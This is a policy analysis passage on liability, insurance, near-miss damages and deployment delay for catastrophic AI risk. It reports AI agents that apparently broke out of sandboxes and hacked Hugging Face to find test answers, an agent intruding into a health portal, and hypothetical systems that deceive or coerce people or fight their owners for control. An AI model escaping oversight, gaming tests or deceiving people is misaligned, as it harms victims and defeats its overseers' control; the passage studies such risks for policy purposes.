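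Premise 4, that those responsible can pay, therefore looks reasonable for the biggest companies and harms of up to perhaps $20 billion, but it fails for much larger harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing an epidemic that would cost $5 trillion, and could halve that chance by delaying a model at a cost of $5 billion. The delay would prevent $25 billion of expected harm but save the company only $2.5 billion in expected damages, so it would release the model on time. The company would probably have even less than $500 billion to pay, because its shares would collapse just when the victims needed the money.

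Trout expected to find that limited assets were the main reason frontier developers take too little care, but concluded that other causes matter at least as much. Developers are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and their competitors can copy much of their safety research. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and guesses that they would not. This is only an intuition about two executives, but if it is right, ensuring that developers can pay won't be enough to make them careful.

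### What insurers will cover

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover some of the harm it does. But by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. One standard exclusion removes cover for injuries, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*.

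Some insurers sell AI policies, but with low limits. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 0.5% of the $10 billion accident in the example. In the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Bloomberg Law describes policies that exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain. Such an exclusion could rule out most frontier models.

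Anthropic's IPO filing similarly warns prospective shareholders that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The insurers agree, though a filing meant to warn investors about risks can be expected to be gloomy.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to help strengthen the AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. A stronger market may not be enough for catastrophic risks. Someone would have to require a developer worth $2 billion to buy $4 billion of extra cover, since the developer has little reason to pay for insurance that would mostly protect other people after it had gone bankrupt.

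### Making developers insure

Compulsory insurance could work like this:

1. A law names the developers that must insure, the harms their policies must cover and the minimum amount.
2. Before a developer reaches a specified stage, it has to show that it has a policy.
3. The insurer inspects the developer's safeguards, sets a premium and attaches conditions, such as round-the-clock monitoring.
4. A developer that becomes safer pays less. One that breaks the conditions can lose its cover, and then it has to stop.
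5. After an accident, the insurer pays the victims up to the policy limit, even if the developer is bankrupt.

The stage chosen in step 2 matters because a requirement to have insurance only before releasing a model would not have applied to OpenAI's July test. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. To cover such cases, developers would need insurance before they test a model's dangerous abilities, and perhaps before they train it.

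Under this arrangement, the insurer does some of a regulator's work. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, and American car insurers developed crashworthiness tests long before the federal government did. An insurer can change its conditions without waiting for a legislature, and it loses money if they are too weak. A study of American drivers found that those who accepted monitoring in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer, even though they were already safer than average.

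But insurers often do this work badly. Some have helped customers hide evidence and pass box-checking exercises, because hiding a failure can be a cheaper way to avoid a payout than preventing one. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks the result depends heavily on how lawmakers write the requirement.

| Choice | Weaker design | Trout's preferred design |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
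| Which harms | A wide range, mostly small | Specified catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers that the developer doesn't own by itself |

Insurers give far more attention to a few large policies than to many small ones, and they can't wait for accident data if the first accident might ruin them. A developer's insurance subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent. Trout also favors clear, strict liability, partly because it gives insurers less room to dispute claims. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer covering the whole industry might prefer to keep safety standards low, since courts tend to judge each company by what the others do.

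The preferred design requires a policy that nobody sells. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. At 10%, the $4 billion policy in the example would cost $400 million a year, ten times the insurer's expected losses. A law requiring an unobtainable policy would stop AI development, which Trout considers a pyrrhic victory.

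Trout proposes that the developers form a *mutual*, an insurance company that its customers own. If they failed to agree, the government could make existing insurers cover the risk jointly, at higher premiums. A mutual returns any surplus to its members and can borrow their engineers. Its members also have a reason to watch one another. Suppose five developers share the cost of each other's accidents equally, up to $4 billion per accident. If one of them skips the monitoring, the other four can expect to pay an extra $16 million a year in total.

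But a mutual with five members would be fragile. Insurance works best when losses are independent, whereas frontier developers use similar methods and could discover the same flaw at the same time. The members might also agree on rules that suit them all or keep out new competitors.

Pricing is another difficulty. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can tell which AI developers are safer. Trout concedes that premiums may depend mostly on crude measures such as a company's size. In the example, the premium would then be $40 million with or without monitoring, giving the developer no extra reason to buy monitoring. A high premium might still discourage some risky work. The insurer could also refuse to cover developers who lacked monitoring, but it would then be relying on a rule and would need to know which rules to set.

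Insurers have a mixed record with other catastrophes. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, coped fairly well with Covid-19, but insurers that covered business interruptions had not realized how exposed they were to a pandemic and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they know about, even without much data, but not dangers that nobody has thought of. Insurers also struggle with harms that take decades to appear, such as those from asbestos.

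### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Utilities did not want to build reactors without cover, and private insurers would not provide enough. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to carry insurance and limits their liability. At first the federal government covered losses above the private policies, but operators later took over that share through their own contributions. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

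The money for victims now comes in two layers. Since January 2024, the operator of each large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, paying up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if necessary. They can spread these payments over several years. With 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers come to about $16.3 billion. The operators owe nothing above that limit, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. For the most serious accidents, operators give up many of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

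Critics of the cap argue that it subsidizes nuclear power, because victims or taxpayers bear any loss above it, and that it weakens operators' incentive to take care. Defenders reply that an operator can't pay more than it owns, and that a guaranteed $16.3 billion is better for victims than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. The 2011 Fukushima disaster supports the defenders on compensation. Japanese law set no cap on the operator's liability. Compensation has exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times the insurance the law required, and the operator, Tepco, could pay it only because the government rescued the company.

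A high cap on liability may not reduce care much. Trout expects companies to take most worthwhile precautions once they stand to lose enough. In the earlier example, a developer adds the $40 million test network to the monitoring once an accident would cost it at least $16 billion. With a cap of $16.3 billion, it would therefore still buy both, even if an accident would do $40 billion of harm. It would skip only precautions that cost more than these relative to the risk they remove.

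That calculation assumes that the company causing the accident pays the whole $16.3 billion, but under Price-Anderson its insurer pays the first $500 million, and then every reactor owner, including the company, contributes about $166 million for each reactor it owns. An operator with one reactor and $5 billion in assets would therefore pay victims far less than it could afford. Sharing the cost probably weakens its incentive to prevent accidents more than the cap does.

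Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars and turn the public against the whole industry. Every owner has to pay for accidents at other companies' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants itself and adjusts its premiums according to what it finds.

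An AI version would need much larger contributions because it would have fewer members. If five developers had to split what remained of the same $16.3 billion after the first $500 million, each would owe nearly $3.2 billion for an accident at any of them. The richest developers could probably afford this, and the shared liability would give them a strong interest in their competitors' safety. Small developers could not pay that much, so lawmakers would have to reduce their shares or keep them from building the most dangerous systems.

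The nuclear precedent also doesn't show that insurance could replace regulation, because Price-Anderson has always operated alongside it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor in the United States and can shut one down before it hurts anyone.

The government is likely to pay for harms above the limit of any pool. The Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials already want a federal backstop for AI liability. A free backstop would give developers no more reason to prevent the largest accidents than they have now, and might give them less if they expected a rescue. Trout proposes that the government charge each developer a premium based on its risk. A flat charge would compensate victims but wouldn't reward developers for taking care. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has this weakness because it relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, and Trout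 thinks such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

### Whether compulsory insurance is still an after-the-fact remedy

Weil admits that compulsory insurance is a hybrid, but the duty to insure is itself prior regulation, because a developer without a policy would be breaking the law even if it never hurt anyone. Lawmakers would also have to decide in advance which models need cover, how much and when.

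Supporters of liability can reply that this is a modest form of regulation. The legislature sets an amount and leaves the technical decisions to insurers, who lose money if they get them wrong. That is an advantage if regulators know less than the industry does. Trout warns that relying on private insurers could keep the government from developing its own expertise, although insurers have sometimes pushed for public rules, as when they lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

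Insurance solves this problem only up to the limit of the coverage. An insurer that has promised to pay up to $20 billion loses the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $5 trillion one, so, like a developer with limited assets, it has no extra financial reason to guard against the larger accident. Weil would address these uninsurable risks by making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes.

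## Charging developers for near misses

Weil's proposal depends on *near misses*, incidents that did limited harm but could easily have been catastrophes. If developers had to pay for what each near miss might have become, they would have a financial reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for.

Criminal law already does something similar. Weil pointed out on AXRP that someone who tries to kill a person gets a longer sentence than someone who merely beats a person up, even if the victim survives in both cases.

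### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed an early version of this idea in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control of it. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and do little harm if it is low. He reasoned that a foom disaster requires many things to go wrong together, so for every disaster there should be many incidents in which only some of them go wrong, such as an AI system trying and failing to hide its plans.

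Under Hanson's rule, a developer whose system hurts someone would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *D* is the damages owed and *H* is the harm the victims suffered. Lawmakers would choose *M*, a fixed sum above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above 1. *N* is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

1. The system was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It could do a wide range of tasks.
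4. It deceived people intentionally.
5. Its owner monitored it negligently.
6. Its values had changed greatly.
7. It fought its owner for control of itself.
8. It stole property that did not belong to its owner.

Liability would be strict, and developers would need insurance if they could not otherwise pay.

Hanson left the values of *M* and *F* open. Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 4, and an AI agent does $10 million of harm with five of the conditions present. The developer would owe ($10 million + $1 million) × 4^5, or about $11.3 billion. *M* matters most when the harm is small. If the agent did only $10,000 of harm with the same five conditions present, the developer would still owe about $1 billion, compared with about $10 million if *M* were zero.

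The result depends far more on *F* and *N* than on the harm. The table keeps *M* at $1 million and *H* at $10 million.

| Multiplier *F* | Three conditions | Five conditions | Eight conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $88 million | $352 million | $2.8 billion |
| 4 | $704 million | $11.3 billion | $721 billion |
| 10 | $11 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1,100 trillion |

According to Weil, Hanson wanted a formula partly to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that it would. Several of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would have to decide whether a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving" counts. With *F* at 4, finding four conditions instead of five would cut the developer's bill from $11.3 billion to $2.8 billion, so both sides would spend heavily arguing about the fifth. Weil also sees no good reason to give all eight conditions the same weight. But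 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of human extinction from AI, wrote, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

### Weil's version

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) bases liability on the size of the risk rather than on a checklist. Courts would add punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability that nobody could enforce after a catastrophe.

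Suppose a developer's work has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. Suppose the same work also has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of causing a smaller incident of the same kind, which the developer could pay for. If courts charge $1 billion for each such incident, on top of the victims' losses, the developer would pay an average of $10 million a year in these charges, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

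The extra charge can change what the developer does. Say a smaller incident costs its victims $10 million, and better isolation would cost $4 million a year and halve both risks. Without the extra charge, isolation saves the developer only $50,000 a year in expected damages. With the charge, it saves just over $5 million, so the developer buys it.

But the developer may have a cheaper option than isolation. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and halves the smaller incidents without affecting the chance of catastrophe. If the charge stays at $1 billion, the filter also saves about $5 million a year, so the developer buys it first. Isolation would then save only another $2.5 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't pay for it and the million people are in as much danger as before.

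This is why Weil asks whether the precautions that prevent the smaller harm would also prevent the larger one. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share of the punitive damages. With *U* for the expected uninsurable harm (Weil writes *N*, which means something else in Hanson's formula), it is

*S* = *U* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

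- *CP* is the victim's own loss, and *CT* is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
- *EP*, an elasticity, measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against this victim's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

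The formula removes the filter's advantage. When smaller incidents become half as likely but the catastrophe does not, the charge for each incident doubles to $2 billion. The filter then saves the developer only $50,000 a year, so the developer buys isolation instead. Weil acknowledges one remaining loophole, which is that a developer that eliminated the smaller incidents entirely would never pay the charge, however large the remaining risk of catastrophe.

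Weil's main example is an AI system that has trouble recruiting people for a risky drug trial, so it deceives and coerces them into joining. In his numerical version, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the participants, this comes to $20 million each in punitive damages.

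Suppose the system also made billing errors that cost patients another $10 million, and the elasticity is 1 for the deception but 0.2 for the errors. The average is 0.6, so the deceived participants would share about $1.67 billion and the overbilled patients $333 million. Preventing deception would save the developer much more than preventing billing errors.

The $2 billion total is probably too low, because the developer pays it only if something goes wrong. If the trial had a 10% chance of ending this way, the developer would pay $200 million on average for imposing $2 billion of risk. The formula, read literally, corrects for this. It uses the payable harm expected in advance, which was only $1 million, so the award rises to $20 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating *CT* from the harm the system actually did, which would bring the award back to $2 billion.

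### Catastrophes without warning

The method can't work if catastrophes come without smaller incidents first, and Weil lists this among its main limits. Developers must expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a near miss before it caused a catastrophe, but they don't need to have had one already.

That seems reasonable for systems with narrow goals, and for those that try something ambitious and fail. It is less reasonable for a system capable enough to wait until it can succeed. Weil replies that even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different one might, so a developer would still have some reason to be careful. This argument assumes the developer doesn't know which kind it has built.

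The events of 2026 suggest that near misses are fairly common in hacking, but they provide little evidence about engineered epidemics. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, finds that incidents per unit of AI use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident are rising. If that continues, there will be fewer near misses to charge for per catastrophe, and the charge for each near miss will have to grow. In the earlier example, the charge would have to be $100 billion if smaller incidents had a yearly chance of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

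A large charge also gives developers a reason to hide near misses or avoid looking for them. OpenAI found its agent's intrusion into the Australian health portal by reviewing past activity. A developer facing a $1 billion charge for each discovery might decide not to carry out such reviews.

### Disagreement about the odds

A jury would have to estimate a risk that experts disagree greatly about. If one expert testifies that the chance of catastrophe was one in a million and another says it was one in 10,000, the charge in the example would be $1 billion by the first estimate and $100 billion by the second.

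Weil suggests estimating the expected harm from tests of the model. For each way the model could cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would try if it could. For example, a 2% chance that a model can carry out a $1 trillion attack, and a one-in-1,000 chance that it would try, give an expected harm of $20 million. Adding up the figures for all the known ways gives a minimum, since evaluators will miss some. The jury would ask what a reasonable developer should have estimated when it trained or deployed the model, without raising the figure just because an incident had occurred.

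Weil has two replies to the worry about disagreement. The first is that every policy for reducing risk depends on some estimate of it, and regulators have to make theirs earlier, when they know less. They must also know which precautions would help. That is a strong argument against detailed rules, but regulators often need a much less precise estimate than a jury, which has to choose a figure. Requiring the $4 million isolation is worthwhile if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above about one in 1.25 million, so a regulator only has to decide whether the chance is above that threshold.

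His second reply is that juries can make large errors as long as the errors average out, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This is true only if developers can pay the largest awards. Suppose juries should award $1 billion, but half award nothing and half award $2 billion. The average award is right, but a developer worth $1 billion can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $500 million on average.

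Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such awards would give developers a very noisy signal about what to fix, and that developers might find it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety. He instead proposes a risk-based premium that developers would pay the government before each large training run. In the example, the developer would pay $10 million every year, whether or not an incident occurred. This equals the average annual near-miss charge but is much less likely to bankrupt the developer.

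To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. This method pays respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which under certain conditions makes honesty the best strategy. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

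Weil has a good objection to fees of this kind. To set them, a government must distinguish careful developers from careless ones before anything has gone wrong, and if it could do that reliably, it could simply decide which systems to allow. Trout's fee, like a duty to insure, is prior regulation.

### What American courts allow

Current American law would block most of Weil's proposal. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which are much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. The Supreme Court has also held that grossly excessive punitive awards violate the constitutional right to due process.

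The most important case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against one of its customers, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. He and his wife won $1 million for their distress and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court threw out the punitive award and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. When the compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount.

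In Weil's drug trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. A limit of nine to one would reduce the punitive damages from $2 billion to $90 million, and a limit of one to one would reduce them to $10 million.

The Court also rejected an argument close to Weil's. Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Economists find this reasoning natural, since a company that rarely gets caught needs a larger penalty when it does. The Supreme Court said the argument had little to do with the harm the couple suffered.

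A more helpful precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil company made a bad-faith claim to another company's drilling rights to reduce the royalties it owed. The victim lost $19,000 in legal costs, but the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much, partly because millions of dollars had been at stake. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct* quotes an example from the case that closely resembles a near miss, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and, by chance, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses.

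But the oil company had acted maliciously, and the millions of dollars at stake were the victim's own. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill would not be parties to the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a $79.5 million punitive award to a smoker's widow. It held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. A lawyer could argue that this ruling doesn't cover a risk to the public, because it concerned injuries that had already happened, but it is still a serious obstacle.

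Another problem is that, in almost every state, damages for a death exclude the value of life to the person who died. Weil notes that if courts applied this rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because no relatives would be left to sue. He doesn't expect judges to go that far, but the rule could lead them to undervalue any catastrophe in which the main harm is loss of life.

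Weil doesn't expect courts to make the changes he wants, and would rely on legislatures. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. It might also satisfy some of the Supreme Court's concerns about fairness by warning developers in advance. Judges compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct, so a law that set large penalties for AI near misses might help justify large awards. But Weil admits that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always limit liability.

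### Who pays and who receives the money

The charge can be more than a developer can pay, which is the same problem it is meant to solve for catastrophes. Suppose the developer in the example has $20 billion and a one in 100 chance of a smaller incident each year. It can pay the full charge only if the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe is at most one in 50,000. If that chance were one in 1,000, the charge should be $1 trillion. Because the developer could pay no more than $20 billion, its expected loss would be at most $200 million a year, or 2% of the $10 billion in expected yearly harm.

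The charge therefore works best when the chance of catastrophe is very small. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would also make developers strictly liable for events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, but would cap that liability and require developers to insure it. This makes payment more certain, but developers would no longer be charged for the whole risk.

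The developer's incentive is the same whoever receives the money. In the drug trial, each participant would get $20 million for a $100,000 injury, which is hard to defend as compensation. Hanson added in 2024 that most of the extra money should go to a much broader group than the victims, and Weil would send part of it to an AI safety fund.

But sending too much of the money elsewhere could weaken the charge. If a participant kept only $2 million of the $20 million, the developer could offer $5 million to settle before the verdict. Both would be better off, and the developer would have paid a quarter of what it should. Lawmakers could prevent this by giving the fund the same share of settlements as of verdicts.

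### The Hugging Face incident as a near miss

Weil applied his proposal to the Hugging Face break-in soon after OpenAI disclosed its role. The harm was limited and could be compensated, but the models might have attacked critical infrastructure instead of looking for test answers. He argued that courts should consider punitive damages scaled to that risk. He conceded that the risk may have been small, since the models were apparently pursuing only the answers. But he wrote that this narrow goal "was the only barrier that held" after OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards and they had escaped.

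Neither method gives a clear figure. Under Hanson's rule, two conditions clearly apply, because the models acted as agents and took someone else's data. Three more are arguable: the range of tasks the models could do, negligent monitoring, and fighting their owner for control, since they broke out of their sandboxes. If Hugging Face lost $10 million (an invented figure), *M* were $1 million and *F* were 4, OpenAI would owe $176 million for two conditions or $11.3 billion for five.

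Under Weil's rule, the argument would mostly be about what OpenAI should have believed before the test. If a reasonable developer would have estimated a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion attack, the expected harm would be $10 million. With a one-in-1,000 chance, it would be $1 billion.

Existing law might permit a smaller award if a jury considered OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests in July reckless. Under the *TXO* decision, Hugging Face could also cite the harm the agents might have done to its own business. It could not easily ask for damages on behalf of power companies and hospitals that the agents never touched.

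### Money set aside before deployment

A developer could also pay before it deploys a system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence. The winner gets a prize worth *V* and pays a deployment cost of *I*. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, a catastrophe costs each developer *D*, whichever of them caused it.

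A developer that deploys first expects to gain π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. If its rival goes first, it expects −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both cases and cancels out, so going first is better whenever *V* is more than *I*/π, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each of two rival developers $5 trillion. Each would rather go first if the prize is worth more than about $111 billion, but deployment is worthwhile for the two together only if the prize is worth more than about $1.2 trillion. This result assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy an equally risky system, but many people in the industry seem to believe something like that.

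Tan would make the developer that deploys first put its own capital at risk, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. Only that developer can lose the money, so it doesn't cancel out. In the example, posting $500 billion would raise the point at which a developer deploys from $111 billion to $167 billion. Raising that point to $1.2 trillion would take $10 trillion of capital, twice the cost of the catastrophe to each developer. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller amounts would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

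The developer must forfeit the capital for something that happens before the catastrophe, because nobody would be left to collect it after human extinction. Tan proposes that developers forfeit it for deploying a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the system later does any harm. That makes posted capital a form of prior regulation, and how well it works depends on the certifier. In Tan's equations, the developer loses the money if the system is unsafe, but under the proposed rule, a developer whose unsafe system was mistakenly certified would keep the money at deployment.

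Posted capital also doesn't reduce the prize for winning, and a developer that expected to dominate the world economy might gladly forfeit $500 billion. Tan would therefore combine posted capital with an agreement to share the winnings. In the example, sharing alone would make the developers wait long enough only if the loser received about 45% of the prize.

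## Harms that cannot be undone or compensated

Near-miss charges and posted capital are meant to make developers pay before a catastrophe, because it may be impossible to do so afterwards. Premise 5, that money or repair can remedy the harm, is roughly true of a stolen database. The central objection to waiting for harm is that this premise is false for some AI risks. But harms can be final in different ways. Tort law is supposed to compensate victims and deter developers, and some final harms prevent only one of these.

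| What happens | Compensation | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Fails | Fails |
| Courts stop functioning | Fails | Fails, unless developers expect the courts to recover |
| Some people die | Fails for the dead, though relatives can receive money | Works if awards are high enough and the developer can pay them |
| The harm continues after someone finds its cause | Partial, until the money runs out | Works only as far as the developer expects to pay later victims |

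If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue. Executives of AI companies have a strong personal reason to prevent this, because they would die too, but that reason doesn't come from the law, and they may think the danger is small.

Courts could stop functioning after a war, a long failure of power and communications, or a coup. A developer that thinks courts have a 50% chance of surviving will count only half of the damages it could owe. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that no single state could remedy a catastrophic AI harm, so such a harm might overwhelm even courts that survived.

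Money can't compensate the dead, but that is a weak argument against liability as a deterrent, at least for accidents that a company could pay for. If a court awards a family $10 million, the developer loses the money even though the award does nothing for the person who died. Cars and medicines kill people too, and tort law can still make their manufacturers more careful. American courts put a low value on a lost life, which weakens the deterrent, but a legislature could change that.

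The last row covers a virus that keeps spreading after investigators trace it to a laboratory, and model weights that strangers have copied. Llama 2, a leading open model in 2023, was a file of about 140 gigabytes that took a little over an hour to download (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). A judge could order a developer to take such a file down, but the existing copies would remain. If those copies did $1 billion of damage a year for 30 years and the developer were worth $10 billion, it could pay for at most a third of the harm, so liability would deter it no more than if the harm were a third as large.

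### What waiting is worth

When a harm cannot be undone, waiting to learn more can be valuable in itself. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of being harmful and, if it is safe, would be worth $10 billion in each of two periods. Waiting one period reveals whether it is safe.

- **Wait.** The system earns nothing in the first period and has a 90% chance of earning $10 billion in the second, so waiting is worth $9 billion on average.
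- **Release now, when the harm is final.** There is a 90% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 10% chance of losing $300 billion. The average is $18 billion − $30 billion, a loss of $12 billion.
- **Release now, when people can stop the harm.** If they can stop it after a loss of $30 billion, the average is $18 billion − $3 billion, a gain of $15 billion.

The chance of harm is the same in each case, but immediate release is best if people can stop the harm and worst if they can't. More generally, if the chance of harm is *p*, the benefit per period is *b* and the loss is *L*, waiting is better when

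*pL* > (1 − *p*)*b*

With the numbers above, this means any loss greater than $90 billion.

Waiting is also better than a permanent ban. If the only choices were to release the system now or never, a ban would be better, because it results in zero rather than a loss of $12 billion. Being able to wait and then decide raises the outcome from zero to $9 billion. Economists call this gain an *option value*.

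A developer that expected to pay for the whole loss would make the same calculation and wait voluntarily. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose $300 billion. To that developer, immediate release is worth $18 billion − $5 billion, or $13 billion, so it releases the system.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the same problem across a whole economy. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. Society learns over time whether the new technology is harmful. If it is, some industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back.

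Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that it is best to adopt a new technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. In their model, industries adopt the technology if the damage it could do there is below a threshold, given in the *Online Appendix*, while the others wait. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so more industries can adopt it.

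Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. In the two-period example, suppose the loss is always eight times what the system would earn in the second period. If it would earn $10 billion in each period, the loss is $80 billion, and releasing now is worth $10 billion, compared with $9 billion for waiting. If its second-period earnings double to $20 billion, the loss doubles to $160 billion. Releasing now is then worth $11 billion, but waiting is worth $18 billion. Growth raises both the earnings and the possible loss in the second period, while the first-period earnings given up by waiting stay the same.

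Companies choose the wrong pace for AI if they don't bear all the damage they might cause. A single rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports economists' tentative view that the best policy might combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular industries.

The model supports caution about where people use AI but gives less guidance on how developers should train it. OpenAI's AI systems broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any industry had adopted them. The model also leaves out foreign rivals that might not slow down, and its recommendations depend on an assumption about how people learn.

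### Four replies to the case for waiting

**People often learn about a technology only by using it.** The economist Joshua Gans (2024) finds that when regulators learn about harms from real use, the best policy is generally to adopt AI faster, especially if they can reverse the decision. Tran also doubts that any assessment in advance can find all the harms that appear only after deployment. In the two-period example, waiting achieves nothing if the regulator is just as uncertain in the second period.

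One answer is to learn from limited use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a sandbox, then use the test results to decide whether to release it widely or withdraw it. They also find that taxing developers for expected harm doesn't produce the best outcome, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and regulators can't observe what developers expect.

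Whether a limited trial is safe depends on how the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose the system starts with 1% of its users. If the benefit and harm both shrink in proportion, the trial and the later release are together worth about $8.8 billion, nearly as much as waiting for perfect information. But if a single copy could start an epidemic, the trial could cause the same $300 billion loss as a full release, and the plan loses about $21 billion on average. Learning from use is therefore a good policy for harms like bad medical advice, where each error affects one patient, but a bad one for harms that a single failure could cause in full.

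**Delay also leads to deaths, which are just as irreversible.** About 60 million people die each year. If a safe AI system would prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so the delay would be worthwhile if it removed that risk entirely. If a year of testing only halved the risk, it would prevent 400,000 expected deaths, fewer than the 600,000 the delay would add.

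This reply shows that waiting is not automatically the safe choice. Regulators can reduce the harm from delay by delaying only dangerous capabilities, since a program that screens possible drugs may not need to be good at hacking. Relying on liability can slow innovation too. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

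Nobody knows the probability of harm, and disagreement about it can change the decision. In the example with a final loss of $300 billion, waiting is better if the chance of harm is above about 3.2%, so someone who puts it at 1% would release the system, while someone who puts it at 10% would wait. If the loss were $30 trillion, the threshold would be about 0.03%, and both would wait. Larger stakes can therefore make it easier to agree on policy, but they also make that agreement depend on very small probabilities, which people estimate badly.

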